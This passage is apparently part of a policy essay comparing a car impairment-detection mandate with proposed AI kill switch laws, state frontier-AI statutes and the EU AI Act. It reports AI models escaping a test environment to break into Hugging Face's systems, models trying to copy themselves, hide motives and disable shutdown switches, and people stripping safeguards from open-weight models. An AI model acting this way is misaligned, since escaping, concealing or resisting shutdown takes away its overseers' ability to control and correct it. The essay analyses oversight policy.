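These signs help to judge whether a company means what it says, but they are a poor guide to whether a hazard is real. They would have wrongly suggested that airbags posed no danger to children, because the carmakers named no condition, dropped the objection when it suited them, and sold passenger airbags in spite of it. Testing the claim would have worked better. General Motors had demonstrated the danger with a child dummy in 1969, but NHTSA did not add child dummies to its airbag standard until 31 years later.

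Companies also change sides. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each limit. Two years earlier OpenAI had opposed a much milder state law. Iacocca changed his position after buyers began to want something different. OpenAI may have changed its position because its models are far more capable than they were in 2024, because it prefers an agreement among companies to a law that a state can enforce, or for both reasons.

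The proposal names a measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also offered Anthropic's figures and cooperation. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would face the same limits, so it has a stake in the outcome. But regulators can test Kaplan's objections without trusting either company, by comparing models' perplexity scores with what the models can do.

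## How proposed AI shutdown and safeguard laws compare with the car mandate

Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 ended its proposed shutdown requirement, but a federal bill revived the idea in July 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Like the car mandate, the bill would require a working safety feature, but the two differ in almost every other way.

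### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two thresholds. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must offer that system, or a product built on it, to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava interprets these thresholds as covering the leading developers and the first firms that build on their models, but not ordinary business users.

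Both thresholds could miss important models. Read literally, the revenue test depends on what a particular system earned last year, and a new system would have earned nothing. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Anthropic had released two successors by November, so a model could be superseded before the Act applied to it. The cost test has the same weakness that critics found in SB 1047. If the price of computing has fallen steadily along the path that the Center for a New American Security projected, 10²⁶ calculations cost about $80 million in 2026, and Anthropic used fewer calculations than that for most of the models it released this year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that would write the rules, could fix both problems, because the bill orders it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and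 then every year.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from running
- cut off users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

The third ability goes well beyond emergencies, since the risk can be a breach of the company's own terms of service. Lieu's office describes a graduated response, from slowing a system down to stopping it, but under the text the Secretary only has to *consider* requiring milder steps, such as disabling one capability or moving a dependent operation to an earlier version.

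The company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. There are four kinds, and none counts if it happens during structured testing:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
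- it escapes control, which means pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last definition is very broad. An AI agent that misreads an instruction and rearranges the wrong customer's files is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 went wrong in this way, the developer would have to report ten incidents a day.

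Once the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the government can order the company to use any of the four abilities, in proportion to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numerical settings that make it work) and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no limit on how long a shutdown lasts and no conditions for restarting.

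Fines run up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a very large company even the higher fine may be cheaper than obeying:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year

If a system earns more than the fines, its owner would lose less money by paying them than by shutting it down. But the Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that ignores a court order faces more serious consequences than the fine.

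Another clause excuses any "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but the clause also seems to keep a company within the law if a bug makes its off switch fail in an emergency and the company fixes the bug three weeks later.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic Caucus. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again, though in a House his party controls. On 1 December he promised a separate bill on safety testing and disclosure before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). Lieu wants Congress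 to set broad principles and leave the details to agencies, because requirements in a statute could go out of date.

### Two incidents that the bill might not cover

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the Act as a response to two recent incidents, but the Act's text probably does not cover either one.

Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test. Homeland Security could reply that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, because the bill's definition of adversarial testing requires one. That argument might bring one of the models under the bill. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined an OpenAI GPT model with another that the company had not yet released. The bill covers only systems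 that a company offers to others, so the unreleased model falls outside it.

The other incident was a government shutdown. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. A person getting round a safeguard fits none of the bill's four kinds of incident, because the model need not resist, hide or pursue anything. The bill lets CISA revise the definitions of companies and systems, but not of incidents.

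The law professor Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The mismatch between the bill and its own examples gives this argument some support. The Act would work best for a released model that misbehaves by itself, which is a real possibility but wasn't the problem in June.

### The two laws side by side

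| | 2021 car mandate | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | A driver who may be impaired, or blood alcohol at or above 0.08 | Loss of control, concealment, resistance to shutdown, or mass harm |
| Who detects it | The car, without the driver's help | The company, which must report it; the bill requires no detector |
| Who decides to intervene | The car's software, on every trip | The Secretary of Homeland Security, case by case |
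| Deadline for the rule | Three years, extendable to six | 90 days |
| Time for companies to comply | Two to three years after the rule | Not specified |
| Escape clause | The Secretary can postpone a standard that would not meet the Safety Act's criteria | No postponement, but companies get 30 days to correct technical defects |
| Test | An objective test, which NHTSA has not yet written | None beforehand; CISA checks after an order |
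| Penalty | Fines per vehicle, and recalls, once a standard exists | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

The Safety Act's fines reach $21,000 per vehicle and $105 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation. Defying a shutdown order for five days could cost an AI company nearly $105 million.

Congress gave NHTSA three years to write the car rule. The bill would give CISA 90 days to write its own. Federal agencies rarely get a proposal through public comment that fast, so CISA would probably miss the deadline. The bill has no provision for a delay and no consequence for one, and unlike the car mandate, it doesn't require a report to Congress explaining why the rule is late.

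The order of the deadlines is odder than their speed. CISA must issue the binding rule within 90 days but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system. Companies would therefore face daily fines for lacking an ability that the government had not yet described in detail. In the 1972 airbag case, Judge Peck made NHTSA specify its crash dummy before enforcing the airbag rule. He based his ruling on the Safety Act's requirement for objective criteria, which the Kill Switch Act lacks. A company could still argue that the rule was arbitrary, as State Farm did about NHTSA's withdrawal of the 1977 standard, but that is a weaker protection.

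Whether 90 days is enough depends on what "shut down" means. If a company only has to stop answering requests on its own servers, 90 days is plenty, and Anthropic did as much in June. The Act would then resemble NHTSA's later standards, which mostly required what carmakers were already fitting. Bhargava reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for similar powers in their contracts, whereas few car buyers would pay for an alcohol detector. But if a company must also stop an agent that has moved to somebody else's computers, the Act would force companies to develop new technology on a schedule about a twelfth as long as the one NHTSA missed.

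Swapping the dates would easily fix the sequence. A drill would be a better remedy, because a shutdown control is the easiest AI safeguard to test and the bill as written doesn't require anyone to use it before an emergency. Governor Newsom's September 2026 order already asks experts to consider a similar idea, a switch whose effectiveness an independent body would continually verify.

### Officials hold the switch, while the car decides for itself

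The car mandate requires the car itself to detect an impaired driver and refuse to operate. Once NHTSA sets the threshold, no official takes part in stopping any particular driver. The AI bill requires only a means of shutting the system down and leaves people to decide when to use it. Bhargava describes that decision as the government's, not a private one. This is quite close to the power that opponents of the car mandate wrongly say Section 24220 creates, which is for the government to turn off a privately owned product remotely.

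The arguments over false alarms in cars therefore do not apply to AI shutdown laws. A detector in every car would make 227 billion decisions a year, so even a tiny error rate would strand millions of people, whereas a Secretary might make one shutdown decision in several years. Accuracy percentages are irrelevant to a decision that rare, which should be judged by the evidence, the procedure and the size of any mistake.

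The safety classifier is the closer parallel to the alcohol detector, since both intervene automatically. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the state laws in force or about to take effect require classifiers. Developers who run them do so voluntarily and set their own thresholds. The car mandate is therefore mostly a precedent for a kind of AI law that legislators have not yet written.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares AI kill switches with the emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions. As a middle possibility, an AI company could connect its monitoring to a similar system that automatically pauses an agent if, for example, it starts copying its own weights. That would put detection back inside the product and bring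 back the car mandate's problems. For example, a detection threshold set too low would keep interrupting legitimate work.

### Who decides, what stops, and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article in the national security journal Lawfare, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear on the first question, since it gives the decision to the Secretary, acting through CISA's director. The stronger objection to this clause is that nobody else has to approve the order before it takes effect. The Secretary must consult two other officials but does not need either's agreement, and no judge reviews the order first. Emergency powers often work this way, though usually with an expiry date.

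The bill sets out a clear procedure for ordering a shutdown but is vague about what justifies one. Ten deaths is a definite threshold, but the criterion of an unintended goal is loose enough that a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find one. A court could review whether the Secretary met the duty to act in proportion, but by then the service may have been off for weeks.

Klaassen and Frazier's strongest question is what the switch would shut off, since the bill does not define "shut down". Feldgoise and colleagues explain that people can interrupt an AI system at many levels, from the software to the network to the chips, and can do so narrowly or broadly at each level. For example, an operator could block one internet address or many, or disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The developer may not control the right switch. A developer can easily block a malicious customer's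 access, but stopping an agent that has escaped without the developer's knowledge might require several cloud providers and network operators to act together, and orders under the bill go only to the covered company.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity quickly as a last resort. Officials would first have to locate the agent. Data centres also have backup power, which kept some running in two recent events that cut their grid connection. The paper concludes that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring the largest hosts to have four abilities to act on their own machines.

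The sponsors reply that the present arrangement is worse. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", after Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order exposed enormous government power over frontier AI with no coherent legal framework for using it. Compared with this, the bill's named decision-maker, list of grounds, report to Congress and route to court are improvements. The reply is less convincing because the bill doesn't stop the government from using export controls the old way, so a Secretary of Commerce who found the new procedure inconvenient could bypass it.

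Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the bill's supporters, says, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers. He may be right, since businesses already ask for this ability. But customers gain little from the government's power to order developers to use it.

### What already binds AI developers

The laws in force mostly require developers to write down how they manage serious risks, follow what they wrote and report what goes wrong. These laws correspond to the management-based rules that NHTSA could not easily use for cars.

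California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers even the models they use only internally, which goes further than the Kill Switch Act. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for not following its own framework, which gives this process requirement some of the force of a feature requirement. If a company's framework promises a classifier, for example, dropping it without publishing the change and the reasons for it is a violation. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can revise the framework as long as it publishes that information.

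New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration, as the trade news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; California allows 15 days. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

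California is moving the same way. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. His executive order of 18 September sped up both and asked a group of experts to recommend further changes within two months (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The options included placing independent verifiers inside the companies' laboratories, adding loss-of-control cases like the Hugging Face attack to the incidents that companies must report, and requiring a kill switch. The order revives parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

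The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Every provider must document its model. If training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes a systemic risk, and the provider must also test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider could reduce the risks by running a classifier, but the Act leaves the method open. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses do require a feature, a stop button or similar way for a person to interrupt the system, but they start later.

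Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that in September negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

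The talks had stalled by the end of that month. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, has also proposed her own framework, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In the House, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand.

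| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Feature or process |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Documentation, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Process |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework, incident reports | Process |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports in 72 hours | Process |
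| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent annual audits | Process |
| California kill switch | Expert advice requested | A verified shutdown control | Feature |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Shutdown ability, incident reports | Feature, with some process |
| Senate draft | Stalled, no text | Duty of care, power to block releases | Neither: a standard of conduct and a release check |

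Legislators have so far finished the laws that require no test of the product, while those that would require one are stalled. Politics explains much of this difference. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, but senators of both parties expected no action, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senator Mark Warner explained that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". The car mandate passed without such a moment, as part of a large infrastructure bill.

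### Where the comparison with cars fails

NHTSA can make a carmaker recall a defective car and repair it for free. No American agency has that power over AI models. CISA would gain the power to stop a system but not to make the company fix it, while Commerce can restrict exports and California can impose fines. The European Commission comes closest, since the AI Act lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. NHTSA relied on recalls when its standards failed in court, but American regulators would have no similar power to fall back on if an early AI rule turned out badly.

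The Senate draft would go beyond anything NHTSA does by creating a power to block the release of an AI model. Carmakers certify their own cars, so this power is more like the approval of new drugs. Car regulation offers almost no evidence on how such a power works.

The second difference is that one person can remove an open-weight model's safeguards for many others. Drivers who disliked the 1974 seat belt interlock each had to disconnect it in their own cars, so although about a third of drivers in 1974 models were still unbelted, the interlock kept working for the rest. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, and a single skilled person can remove its trained refusals and publish the altered copy for everyone who wants an unrestricted model. It hardly matters how many users could remove the safeguard themselves. The Kill Switch Act does not try to solve this. It covers companies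 that host a model or offer it through an interface, and only directs CISA to take account of how developers make their weights available. A developer that only publishes a model, and earns nothing from hosting it, would probably have no obligations under the Act. The EU's law also exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they carry systemic risk.

Shutting down an AI service can also hurt many people who have done nothing dangerous, whereas a car that refuses to start strands the people who were going to ride in it. Suppose the Secretary stops a system by mistake and the company has to wait out the full reconsideration period, 48 hours to petition and five days for an answer. If customers value the service at no more than they pay for it, the loss reaches the $100 million that the bill itself counts as a major incident when:

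yearly revenue = $100 million × 365 ÷ 7 = about $5.2 billion

For systems bigger than that, a mistaken week-long shutdown could do as much economic damage as the incident it was meant to stop. Customers who can switch to a rival would lose less, while a hospital that has built its records system on one model could lose far more. The bill requires CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but it does not require companies to have a backup. The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen take this worry to an extreme in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Their claim seems overstated for a power that begins with slowing a system down, but less so if officials order a full shutdown first, as Commerce in effect did.

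The last and most fundamental difference is that an AI system can be both the hazard and the machine that the safeguard runs on. A drunk driver may cheat an alcohol detector, but the alcohol itself does not react to being measured. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch to avoid a shutdown. Some of the bill's supporters cite similar behaviour in controlled tests.

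The Act counts resistance and concealment as incidents in themselves, and the car mandate has no similar clause. But a company can report only the concealment it detects, and the Act's definition excludes the tests in which researchers most often detect it. There is a good reason for the exclusion, since companies would have a motive to test less if a failed test could bring a shutdown order. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report such test results to CISA without letting the agency base an order on them.
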